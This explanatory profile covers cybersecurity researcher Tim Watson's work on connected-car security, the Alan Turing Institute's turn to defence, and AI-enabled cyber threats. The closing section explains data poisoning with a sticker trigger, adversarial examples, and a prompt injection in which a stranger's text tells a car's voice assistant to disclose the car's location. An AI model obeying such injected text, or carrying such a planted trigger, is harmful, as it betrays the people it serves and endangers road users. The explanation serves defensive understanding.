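# Tim Watson on AI, cybersecurity and UK national security

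## Who is Tim Watson, and what did his earlier security research cover?

Tim Watson is a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University in England and directs defence and security work at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Much of his research concerns computers that control something physical, such as a car or a factory, where an attack can injure people as well as expose their data.

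### Career

Watson was director of the Cyber Security Centre at WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering and manufacturing department, when the Journal of Information Warfare published *Tim Watson*, which credits him with more than 25 years' experience in computing and academia. He had already consulted for some of the largest telecoms, power and oil companies, and was advising various parts of the UK government and several standards bodies. The European Union was funding his work on cybercrime, and the Ministry of Defence was funding research into automated defence, secure remote working and insider threats (harm done to an organisation by its own people).

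In January 2022 Watson became Programme Director for Defence and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Institute, he was also professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University and director of its Cyber Security Centre while he held that post. He also chaired the Research Excellence Board of PETRAS, a UK research consortium on the security of internet-connected devices. In February 2024 the Institute made him one of four Directors of Science and Innovation, responsible for defence and national security, according to Loughborough University's announcement, *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed as one of four new Alan Turing Institute directors*.

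His current Loughborough University profile, *Professor Tim Watson*, gives his university post as Director of the Cyber Institute. It also shows that much of his funding now comes from the security side of government. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has funded projects that build AI-based synthetic environments and simulated users. The Foreign Office has funded research on smart cities, vehicles and anomaly detection, and the Ministry of Defence has funded work on countering improvised explosive devices.

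His research involved machine learning well before he joined the Institute. Loughborough University's *Publications for Tim Watson* lists papers from 2017 on algorithms that detect web attacks and spam, along with others on insider threats, shipping and educational games. His experiments with AI that defends networks began in 2023.

### A connected car and its signed messages

In this research, a cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical equipment. A connected car is an example. If a driver brakes hard just beyond a bend, the car can broadcast a radio warning, and a car behind that receives it can start to slow before its driver sees anything. A false message could therefore cause a crash.

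The radio link is one of many parts of the car's attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. Fernandez de Arroyabe, Watson and Angelopoulou (2022), in *Cybersecurity in the Automotive Industry*, list tyre-pressure sensors that transmit wirelessly, mostly without cryptographic protection, along with remote keys and the phone apps that unlock doors or run the heating. They rate the infotainment unit as the most vulnerable part because its software is complex, many outside companies supply it and it can connect to the internet. False data sent to the brake controller could stop the anti-lock brakes from working.

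Transport, like power, water and telecoms, is also part of a country's critical national infrastructure, the systems it cannot do without. An attack on one car may end in one accident, but one that works on every car of a model could take a whole fleet off the road.

Digital signatures are the usual defence against forged warnings. The sending car combines a secret number, its private key, with the message to compute a signature. The receiving car checks the signature with the matching public key, and cannot use the message until the check is finished. A forger without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and any change to the message on the way makes the check fail. Watson's 2017 paper on the subject deals with one common method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA).

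### Which signature to check first

Checking takes time, so messages can arrive faster than a car can check them. If one check takes four milliseconds, the car can handle 250 messages a second, enough for 25 neighbours that each send ten. At a busy motorway junction, 200 cars might be within radio range, sending 2,000 messages every second. After one second, 1,750 of them would still be waiting, which is seven seconds of work, and a warning from the car in front may be among the last to be checked.

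Chen, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *CAESAR*, proposed checking the important messages first. Watson, then at Warwick, co-wrote the four-page conference paper with four others. Their scheme replaces the single queue with several of different priority and assigns each message to one according to how critical it is. The processor serves the higher-priority queues first. To schedule the work, CAESAR uses a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of possible states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. For a queue, the state can be the number of messages waiting, so a designer can use the model to calculate how the queue will grow or shrink under a given load.

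In a related scheme from researchers at WMG, how critical a message is depends on a vehicle's distance, direction of travel or position on the road, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Under such rules, a car just ahead in the same lane would take priority over one driving away on the opposite carriageway.

The CAESAR team found in simulations that their scheme was accurate and did better than existing ones on several measures of safety awareness, which is roughly how well a car is kept informed about nearby dangers.

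Emergencies are harder to handle because many cars send urgent warnings at once, so sorting by urgency no longer separates them well. Programmers call this a thundering herd, where one event wakes many processes that compete for the same resource. The same five researchers addressed the problem in 2018, also during Watson's Warwick years, with ATHENA, which ranks the broadcasting vehicles using PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages.

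PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In its standard form, with N pages, the score of page i is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

where the sum runs over every page j that links to i, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page thus shares out its own score among the pages it links to, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. ATHENA applies the idea to traffic, using the transmission of messages between vehicles to work out which senders rank highest. In simulation it was efficient and outperformed the schemes that the team compared it with.

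Both results come from simulated traffic. The schemes change the order in which messages are checked, not the speed of each check. This is useful when the messages are genuine but too numerous. It is less clear how much it would help against an attacker who floods the road with forged messages designed to look urgent, since these could go straight into the top queue and would still take processor time to reject.

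Other researchers later addressed the same attack. *Accountable, Scalable and DoS-resilient Secure Vehicular Communication* (2025) reports that when cars check every signature in order of arrival, a flood of bogus messages causes between 50% and nearly 100% of the genuine ones to expire unread. The scheme it proposes cut the average delay to 50 milliseconds and the share of expired messages to under 1%, with modest extra communication. The comparison used checking in order of arrival as the current standard, eight years after CAESAR.

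### Security after the car is sold

Watson's later automotive papers move from the mathematics of queues to the management problem of who keeps a car secure and for how long. In the 2022 review by Fernandez de Arroyabe and colleagues, Watson is still affiliated with Warwick, as are his two co-authors. In September 2021 they searched two large databases of academic papers, finding 326 suitable items in Web of Science and 236 in Scopus. They removed 25 duplicates, leaving 537, and then cut the total to 517 by checking titles, abstracts and keywords by hand. They then used a statistics package to map which keywords tend to occur together.

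The map has four clusters. The first covers why cars need to be secured at all, and the second covers vehicle engineering, including suppliers, safety rules and standards. The third covers smart vehicles, where the car is one more device in a connected city. The fourth applies methods from ordinary IT security to cars. The field is young, with the number of papers per year rising from 18 in 2015 to 100 in 2021.

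The gaps in the research are more useful than the clusters. Very few papers dealt with the supply chain, although many companies separately develop the parts of a car. Researchers had not settled what a vehicle's security requirements should be, even with a new international standard, ISO/SAE 21434, because technology differs so much between manufacturers and even between models from the same manufacturer. Existing research also largely left out the period after a car is sold, when a patch may hide a design flaw without removing it and may introduce another vulnerability.

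The review recommends a security model that covers a car from first design to recycling. The model includes suppliers, protects each layer of the vehicle's systems separately, and uses what manufacturers learn from incidents in later updates. But the team excluded highly mathematical papers and works that describe software or technical solutions, which would probably have ruled out CAESAR and ATHENA. The gaps are therefore better evidence about research on organising vehicle security than about the technical work.

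In *Cybersecurity Maintenance in the Automotive Industry Challenges and Solutions*, a paper from Loughborough, Fernandez de Arroyabe, Watson and Phillips (2024) studied the neglected problem of keeping vehicles secure after sale. They applied topic modelling to the titles and abstracts of 517 papers. This statistical technique treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. The software finds the topics, but a person must choose how many to look for. The team compared models with between 5 and 80 topics and chose 20.

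Cost had the highest average share in journal articles, at 0.248, or about a quarter. The vehicle's capacity to take on new security features was next at 0.163. The ability of dealers to maintain security systems and the growing number of connections to the car each scored 0.105. These figures measure how much researchers write about a subject, which is at best a rough guide to how much it troubles a manufacturer.

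The two automotive papers are also not independent of each other, because they seem to analyse the same collection of publications. The 2024 paper dates its search to October 2022, more than a year after the review's search, and gives different search terms. But both papers report the same counts at every step, from the 326 and 236 items down to the 517 publications, and the same breakdown by country.

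The neglect has a plausible commercial explanation. Security costs manufacturers money and gives buyers nothing to enjoy, so manufacturers have an incentive to do just enough to get a car approved for sale. They do not normally maintain security beyond the warranty period, although cars stay on the road for many years, change hands and visit independent garages.

The paper's main proposal is a cyber warranty. The manufacturer would cover a fixed number of years, or the owner would pay for continued updates. If cover lapsed, the vulnerable features would have to be securely disabled, perhaps Bluetooth, other wireless connections or even the infotainment system. That cannot work for parts the car needs to function, such as keyless entry in a car that came without a key, or cameras that replace its mirrors. The team suggest patching these during the regular roadworthiness test, the MOT in the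 UK.

They also suggest a system like the one used to verify websites, so that a car can tell which other vehicles, charging stations and traffic systems to trust. For messages inside the car they favour lightweight encryption, because an instruction to a brake or a wiper is useful only for a moment and the car has little computing power to spare. Limited computing power was also the starting point for CAESAR.

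The team also give an environmental reason for maintaining cars' security. Building an electric car causes more pollution than building a petrol one, and the car makes up the difference only as it is driven. Drawing on a report by the carmaker Polestar, the paper says this takes 50,000 kilometres or more on renewable electricity. Owners may scrap their cars sooner if security support ends too early, so the team want manufacturers and suppliers to maintain it at least until that point.

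The paper raises open questions about these proposals, such as whether a cyber warranty would survive a resale or an unofficial modification, and whether the carmaker or the supplier should pay when a supplier's part is flawed. It also lacks validation with real-world data and acknowledges this limit.

### Factories and digital twins

Watson's research extended beyond cars. In 2016 he published a paper with Boyes and Isbell on secure cyber-physical systems in the critical infrastructure of future cities. In 2018, while at Warwick, he published a framework with Boyes, Hallaq and Cunningham for analysing the industrial internet of things, the network of connected sensors, controllers and machines that run a factory or power plant. These plants share several difficulties with cars: they mix old and new equipment, use parts from many suppliers, and connect to systems originally designed to stand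 alone.

The 2022 review cites the 2018 framework among studies that help to define security for vehicles. Like Boyes, it argues that the security of a cyber-physical system covers more than information. For a car, it covers the occupants' safety and privacy, the financial and reputational damage of an attack, and whether the vehicle remains usable.

In 2022, the year Watson joined the Institute, Boyes and Watson published an article on digital twins in *Computers in Industry*, the same journal as the 2018 article. A digital twin is a software replica of a physical system, which engineers can use to monitor the real system or test a change before making it. The article presents a framework for analysing digital twins and a set of open issues.

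By 2025 Watson was looking at the same technology from the attacker's side. With Peck and Phillips he published *Treasure maps and special effects*, a conference paper on what a digital twin offers to attackers. Loughborough University lists it among several recent papers by the three on cyber-physical threats and related subjects. A digital twin can create new ways to attack the system it copies. A replica of a water-treatment plant that is accurate enough for planning a repair could also be a treasure map for an intruder planning sabotage, because it shows which pump or valve matters most. If somebody tampers with the replica, operators who rely on it may misjudge what the real plant is doing.

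## What has Watson led at the Alan Turing Institute, and what is it meant to do for UK defence?

In January 2022 Watson took charge of a programme that does AI research for the parts of government that defend the country and gather intelligence. According to C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, the programme's long-term partners include GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend their networks. They also include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and Defence Digital, the ministry's technology organisation. GCHQ has funded some of Watson's projects, and the Ministry of Defence paid to set up one of the programme's centres.

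C2D3 lists three aims for the programme: to help defence and security agencies keep people safe, to protect the privacy and security of citizens, institutions and industry, and to help societies around the world benefit from new technology. By July 2026, the Alan Turing Institute was describing a narrower purpose in a job advertisement, which was to keep the UK and the people who live there safe by giving the country and its allies a strategic advantage in AI. That description omits privacy and the benefits to societies around the world. A job advertisement is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the change fits what ministers had been demanding in the meantime.

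The Institute made Watson its director for defence and national security in February 2024. In remarks that Loughborough University published with the news, he said that protecting people "here in the UK and around the world" was vitally important work, and that he wanted to "help make the world safer through the application of AI and data science". He spoke in general terms and gave no indication of his views on AI in weapons or in choosing targets.

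Watson took up his new post under a new structure, in which the Institute organised its work around three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. He led the third, so defence was at that point one of three equal priorities.

### The research centres

The Defence Centre for AI Research, the oldest defence centre with a clear date, began in Watson's first year. *Dstl announces Defence Centre for AI Research* (Say, 2022) reported that Dstl announced the centre in July 2022 and formed it with the Institute. The money came through the Ministry of Defence's Chief Scientific Adviser. One of the centre's first subjects was low-shot learning, which means training a system from very few examples. Armed forces may need this when they want software to recognise a new type of vehicle but have only a handful of photographs.

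Other work in the programme is for intelligence analysts, who collect far more material than they can read. According to the University of Warwick, the AiTASHA project is meant to help them decide which data a person should look at first and which new data to acquire. Analysts still make the judgements, but the software influences what they see, so a bad ranking could hide something important without anybody noticing.

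Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* lists three centres as the Institute's existing work in this area. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre seems to be the 2022 centre under a later name. The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre builds software that protects networks. Staff at the policy arm, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), study technology and national security and write reports for officials and ministers.

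In April 2026, the Institute added a fourth centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA). It does research and gives advice on "responsible, resilient and effective AI for Defence", as the Institute put it in an advertisement for the centre's deputy lead. Its work includes public reports and closed-door events with senior defence officials. CETaS does similar work for a wider audience.

The programme also has its own engineering team, Turing Integrated Research Engineering, which works with the Alan Turing Institute's national security partners. In autumn 2026 the Institute was recruiting for the team in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters.

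### Who runs the programme now

Watson's undated Loughborough profile still lists him as a director at the Institute. But London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery*, an undated speaker biography, lists Jeffery as Co-Director of Defence and National Security. Jeffery spent most of his career in government, working on foreign policy and national security, and his last job there was bringing disruptive technologies into use. At the Institute he leads the delivery of research and development for UK and allied partners, including the cyber defence team's work with the NCSC.

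The AIDA advertisement of July 2026 also mentions an unnamed "Co-Director D&NS", which implies that there are two. Watson is the most likely candidate, since he became director in 2024 and his university still gives him the title, but this is an inference.

### How defence became the main business

The Institute opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science and added AI two years later. In 2024 the Conservative government gave it £100 million. The Labour government that followed pressed it to concentrate on defence.

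In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Institute's board, that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities (quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*). He also wanted the Institute to reorient its other research to support this focus and to strengthen the UK's sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or keep running without another country's permission.

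Kyle could insist because the Institute depends on public money. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported staff allegations that he had threatened to withdraw its funding. The letter supports a milder version of that allegation. Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025) reported that Kyle told the Institute future government funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out. He also suggested an overhaul of its leadership.

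The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, also called for change that month, including a completely new board. It argued that the Institute had spread itself too thin over health, the environment and ethics while ignoring defence and national security, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). The complaint about breadth is easy to believe, given how many projects the Institute soon dropped. The claim that it ignored defence and national security is overstated, since Watson's programme had been working with GCHQ and Dstl for years.

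The Institute gave way quickly. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published a reply agreeing to "step up" the defence work. They also promised to continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims or the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying that the reorganisation she had led was concluding and that it was the right time for new leadership. Besides Kyle's letter, she had faced staff anger about job cuts and cancelled projects. In August, whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accusing the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing in the charity's mission. Kyle lost the science post in a reshuffle in September, but his successor, Liz Kendall, did not reverse the policy.

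In October 2025 the Institute launched a new science and innovation programme, having closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects that did not fit it. One new mission was to develop tools that defend critical national infrastructure against cyber attacks. Some civil research continued, including digital twins of hearts for the National Health Service and better weather forecasts.

The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore who had commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre, to recommend how the Institute could best support the government in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November 2025.

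The next push came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds much of the country's research. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026) reported in April that the reviewers had found clear evidence of scientific excellence but were not yet satisfied with the Institute's value for money or how well its work matched national needs. The first recommendation in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* is a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core". The panel also wanted outside scientific advice restored. UKRI said it would help the incoming chief executive draw up a plan by September 2026 and then have it independently assessed.

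George Williamson, the new chief executive, had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. His appointment fits the direction Kyle had set. Within about a year, the field Watson directed had gone from one of the Institute's three priorities to its main focus.

### What the change costs

Christian de Vartavan, who runs a blockchain consultancy in London, attacked the policy in *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, published by Lib Dem Voice in September 2025. He argued that defence AI needs specialist oversight, as well as special facilities, security clearances and procedures that a converted civil institute is ill-equipped to provide. He wanted a separate organisation for defence AI so that the Institute could keep working for the public on health, the environment and policy.

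The first half of this argument is weaker than the second, because the Institute already has experience in defence and security. It has worked with GCHQ for years, and De Vartavan himself lists its defence research centre among the UK's existing specialist bodies. In August 2026 the Institute also advertised for a researcher on protecting infrastructure, who had to be eligible for security clearance.

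The criticism that the Institute is losing its civil research is harder to answer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, told Times Higher Education (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that making defence virtually the Institute's only work was "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was", though he did not object to defence work as such. He also accused the government of using defence as cover for a wider failure of the institution. He said the country needs dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI, and he had wanted the Institute to provide it. An unnamed employee, who had consulted colleagues, called a single focus "too narrow" because AI is useful for so many other national priorities.

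According to the same article, leaders told a staff meeting that health and environment research might continue with money from outside government. They allegedly added that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, the area Clement-Jones cared about. The science department replied that the Institute was independent but relied heavily on public funding, so it was fair for the government to have some input.

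A member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to make sure that the new cyber defence programme did not affect funding for the Institute's non-defence research. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 12 November 2025 that health and the environment were still two of the three grand challenges, and that the infrastructure mission sat within that framework (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). She then welcomed the chair's commitment to "doubling down" on defence, national security and sovereign capability.

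That was not a promise of money. Five months later UKRI recommended a single mission, which made the reassurance about three grand challenges look out of date. Some civil research remained, though. In July 2026 the Institute was still advertising two fixed-term posts in its environment directorate.

### The case for sovereign AI

Williamson set out his priorities in an interview with *The Guardian* in October 2026. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he said, or on ones that somebody could restrict or switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He had a recent example, as the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, an American AI company, in June. Such models normally run on computers the supplier controls, and customers use them over the internet, so access can end without anyone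 touching a machine in Britain.

Williamson was most concerned about defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare. As a modest remedy, he suggested that the Institute, which cannot match the budgets of the big AI companies, could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. He thought the UK should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission. He named national resilience as the Institute's main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity. These are Williamson's opinions and should not be attributed to Watson.

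CETaS had already published research that supports this kind of strategy. In an April 2026 report, it warned that the UK could fall behind if it focused only on building larger models, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*. The researchers expected future breakthroughs to come from a mix of techniques, including hybrid systems and specialised models. If they are right, a country with less money has a better chance of competing. But the forecast suits an institute that cannot afford the largest models, so it would be more convincing from someone with less at stake.

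Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also worry about a "foreign kill switch", but they prefer running the most advanced models on computers in the UK to building a British equivalent. In a white paper, they argue that competing head-on with the US and China is nearly impossible because both have invested so much money, infrastructure and talent.

A small British model is safe from foreign withdrawal but may not be good enough for the hardest tasks. A foreign model on British computers can be much more capable, and it could keep working after a political quarrel. However, its owner must first agree to hand it over and could refuse to supply the next version. A ministry might reasonably want both, using a capable foreign model for most work and keeping a weaker British one in reserve.

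### Are the safeguards keeping up?

Control over a military AI system is of limited use if the system is unreliable. Cole and Wilkinson argued in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026) that rapid investment could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. They want mandatory testing, openness about how the armed forces are introducing AI, and a larger British role in shaping international rules.

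Cole and Wilkinson describe the UK as moving fast on military AI. On 24 August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a partnership that lets the UK train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. On 22 September he announced another with the United States on AI and autonomy. The government's Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson add that relying on American technology brings its own risks, and that some British policymakers doubt whether the US is a trustworthy ally.

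Critics of military AI take their examples of harm from other countries' wars. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in Ukraine. In the Iran war, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because of out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly picked the target and the people checking it missed the error. Cases like this show how military AI can fail even with a person in charge. Neither case is evidence that British safeguards have failed, although secrecy would make such evidence hard to get. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) complains of secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards, and fears for human control.

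Ministers had recognised part of the problem before these articles appeared. Luke Pollard, speaking as a defence minister, said that a few overseas countries develop most of the leading AI, which makes it hard to balance the capabilities the UK wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need", according to the UK Defence Journal. Assurance here means evidence that a system will behave as intended. Pollard proposed international cooperation, work with industry and investment at home. These may help, but none is the test Cole and Wilkinson are asking for, which a system must pass before the forces use it.

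*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the trade association techUK, argues that a government that cannot work out for itself how a system fails has to trust the seller, and so is not really in control. The article recommends three kinds of test. The first is red-teaming, in which people attack the system as an enemy would. The second uses data unlike the data the system learned from, such as snowy landscapes if it trained on summer ones. The third checks whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 90% sure of each of 100 identifications, about 90 should be correct.

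The Institute could do some of this work, which fits AIDA's remit of responsible and resilient defence AI. But the centre also has to find money. In July 2026 it advertised for a deputy lead with a record of winning grants from government funders of defence AI policy, who would help put the centre on a sound financial footing. Researchers who need government grants can give the Ministry of Defence frank advice in private, but they may find it harder to criticise the ministry in public.

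## What has Watson said about AI-enabled attacks and about attacks on AI systems?

### Watson's own remarks

Few of Watson's public remarks about threats are recorded in writing. The fullest record is of a panel on AI and defence on 25 July 2023, when he was still the Institute's programme director. He appeared with Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, and Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Commons Defence Committee. The Henry Jackson Society, which organised the panel, summarised the discussion in its own words in *AI and the Future of Defence* (2023).

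According to the summary, he opened by distinguishing a country's sovereign AI capability from strategic advantage. The summary does not explain the distinction, but a country can have one without the other, for instance if its home-built models are worse than its rivals'.

Watson also discussed AI speeding up warfare and its potential to spread disinformation before violent conflict. He closed by urging the government to fund education in AI and cybersecurity. Ellwood called for global regulation, and Cummings raised the problem of human error in AI code. The panel discussed China as a potential threat, but the summary attributes no view on China to Watson.

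He later joined David Wells, a security consultant, on a podcast from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). ICCT's announcement, *Episode 1*, lists the subjects as the role of AI in national security, the challenges and opportunities it brings, and its possible influence on threats in Europe and beyond. The announcement gives no date and reports no opinions, though Watson's job title shows that the episode came after his promotion in February 2024.

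### Hostile acts short of war

Watson discusses threats more in his joint papers. He wrote those on cyber conflict with his Loughborough University colleagues Shu-Jui Chang, the first author, and Iain Phillips, so the arguments belong to all three.

In the earliest paper, *Is your AI in cyber research still capable of leaping forwards*, Chang, Watson and Phillips (2023) compared how the US and Chinese armed forces approach AI in cyber conflict, in order to advise Taiwan. They found that both countries gave top priority to weaknesses in the supply chain, meaning the risk that a bought-in chip or piece of software arrives with a flaw or a backdoor. The second American priority was stronger defence, while China's was intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They urged Taiwan to consider adjusting its strategy to avoid falling behind.

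Much more evidence on China has since appeared. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wanted to buy, which is often more revealing than what it says about strategy. But they selected requests related to command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, so their study cannot show whether surveillance ranks second to supply chains.

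Chang's later work with Watson concerns the "grey zone", where states and other groups pursue political, economic or military aims while stopping short of open conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of the Cyber Grey Zone* (2025), by Chang, Watson and Phillips, sets out a way to sort such acts and judge how close they come to war. It arranges five blocks in a pyramid, with frequent, low-tension events at the bottom.

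Suppose somebody spreads a rumour that a country's banks are failing and floods their websites with traffic so that customers cannot log in. This incident is the lowest block. In the technical analysis, investigators try to find out who did it, why, and how much damage could follow. The strategic context comes next, where a government might decide that the aim was panic and respond with rapid fact-checking. Operational preparation covers planning and exercises, often with allies. Legality and political will are at the top because politicians ultimately decide whether to escalate.

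The team built the pyramid from published research, observation at seven conferences, and interviews with experienced managers and officials for case studies of the Taiwan Strait and NATO countries. They dropped the distinction between state and non-state attackers because interviewees said it made little practical difference. They admit that this may hide differences in motive, and that real conflicts do not escalate neatly from one level to the next. In a companion paper in *Exploring Cyberspace and the Grey Zone*, Chang, Watson and Phillips (2025) report what they observed at seven events.

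The framework paper criticises security teams for producing statistics about alerts, many of which are false alarms, when they could be improving the rules that trigger them. Analysts also often lack the authority to act immediately, which gives an intruder more time. Autonomous cyber defence, in which software responds without waiting for a human, is one possible way to reduce that delay.

The paper acknowledges that it does not address AI-driven attacks. It does, however, discuss the offence-defence balance, an idea from the study of conventional war that is useful here. In simplified form,

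balance = cost of a successful attack / cost of the defence

If an attack costs £50,000 and the defence costs £100,000, the balance is 0.5. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to £5,000 and does nothing for the defender, the balance falls to 0.05. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, the balance stays at 0.5. So evidence that AI helps attackers does not by itself show that they are winning.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

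AI reduces the work an attacker has to do. It can read code, suggest where a flaw might be, write a program to exploit it and try again when the program fails. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC expects this to be the most significant effect of AI on cyber attacks. It also expects more attacks on systems whose owners have not installed security updates. An update can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

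AI also makes deception more convincing. A language model can write a fluent message in a colleague's style, and other systems can imitate a face or voice. According to the University of Queensland (2025), one employee transferred more than US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of his co-workers.

The third saving is in labour, because software can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a human fraudster can. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that future systems could carry out entire attacks without human involvement. It adds that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, who may not care what else breaks.

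Researchers at CETaS, the Institute's policy centre, found a sharp acceleration in AI-enabled crime, especially financial crime, phishing and romance scams, ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* reported. Criminals were exploiting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which had fewer safeguards. The researchers proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency to record which AI tools are misused and help police use AI against criminals. They also acknowledged that law enforcement lacks the necessary skills.

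At the CETaS showcase in 2026, speakers discussed a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws in real systems and exploit them by itself. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, CETaS director Alexander Babuta was optimistic because companies could use such models to find and repair their own flaws first.

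Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh gave another reason for calm, a study of online crime forums from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the end of 2025. It found that products sold as "dark AI" for criminals had made little impact, and that most forum members lacked the skills to use ordinary AI tools effectively for crime. Members mainly used these tools for hobby projects and routine administration in their businesses. But the study ended before Mythos, and people who chat on forums may be less skilled than those who keep quiet.

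Adam Beaumont, interim director of the government's AI Security Institute, was more worried. His staff had watched a model complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. They estimated that the attack would take a skilled professional 20 hours. "It was a system that hacked," he said. A simulation is weaker evidence about attacks on a real company whose staff notice an intruder and respond.

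Criminals' use of AI has also advanced since Collier's study. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), by George Balston for the defence think tank RUSI, cites a Google report from May about a gang preparing to attack many targets through a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists. Google had high confidence that AI had helped to develop the attack. RUSI's undated profile, *George Balston*, lists him as deputy director of the Institute's defence and security programme, which Watson led, but the argument is Balston's own.

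American companies also can't keep the advantage for defenders simply by restricting their own models. According to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, security researchers said that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI matched the latest American ones at finding bugs but lagged in other tasks.

Finding more flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Suppose attackers exploit one in every hundred known flaws. If AI doubles the number of known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000, they would exploit 1,000 instead of 500, unless owners install fixes faster.

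Babuta's argument is weakest on repairs, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the system's owner installs a fix. In April 2026 Microsoft released its second-largest monthly batch of security fixes, just short of the October 2025 record, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC had already warned that system owners face a race to deal with flaws, and bigger batches give them more work.

For now, AI probably helps attackers more where repairs are slow, and defenders more where they can find a flaw and install the fix quickly. A large software company with its own engineers may benefit overall, but the owner of a ten-year-old car, or of a power station that cannot stop for an update, probably will not. Watson spent much of his career studying cyber-physical systems such as these cars and power stations.

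### How people attack AI systems

Defenders who use AI also need AI security, which means protecting the AI itself against people who try to steal, corrupt or mislead it. In 2017, Watson and five others presented a paper on a related problem at a conference in Brighton. *Data fidelity* (Sample, Watson and colleagues, 2017) called the fidelity of data the "soft underbelly" of security.

Char Sample, the first author, explained the idea in her own articles. In *Why data fidelity is crucial for enterprise cybersecurity*, she argues that security teams cannot be effective if they do not trust their data. In a later TechTarget article, she recommends judging data in the context in which it was created. For example, if somebody moved a furnace sensor outside, it might report 20°C in a message with a valid digital signature. But if the furnace is burning fuel at full power, the reading must be wrong.

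Machine learning makes this problem more serious because the data determines how the system behaves. Durbin (2026) warns in *The Next Cybersecurity Crisis Isn’t Breaches* that even a tiny change in training data can make harmful outputs much more likely.

A car that recognises road signs and has a voice assistant can illustrate the main kinds of attack. Its system learns the signs from a large collection of labelled photographs. In an attack called data poisoning, someone who can add to the collection might include photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker and label them as speed limits. The finished system would read ordinary stop signs correctly and could pass its tests, but it would misread a stop sign with that sticker on a real road.

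An attacker can also leave the training alone and change what the car sees. University of Cambridge's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the announcement of a talk, gives the example of painting a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for something else. Such an input is an adversarial example. If x is the original image and f(x) is the system's answer, the attacker looks for a change d such that

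f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with d no larger than some small limit

The limit keeps the change too small for a person to notice. The attack works because the system relies on pixel patterns that people ignore.

The voice assistant has a different weakness. If it uses a language model to read messages aloud, a stranger could send a text that includes an instruction to reply with the car's location. The model receives the driver's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream of words, so it may follow the instruction in the text. This attack is called prompt injection. Filters catch some attempts, but it is safer to stop the assistant from sending anything without the driver's approval.

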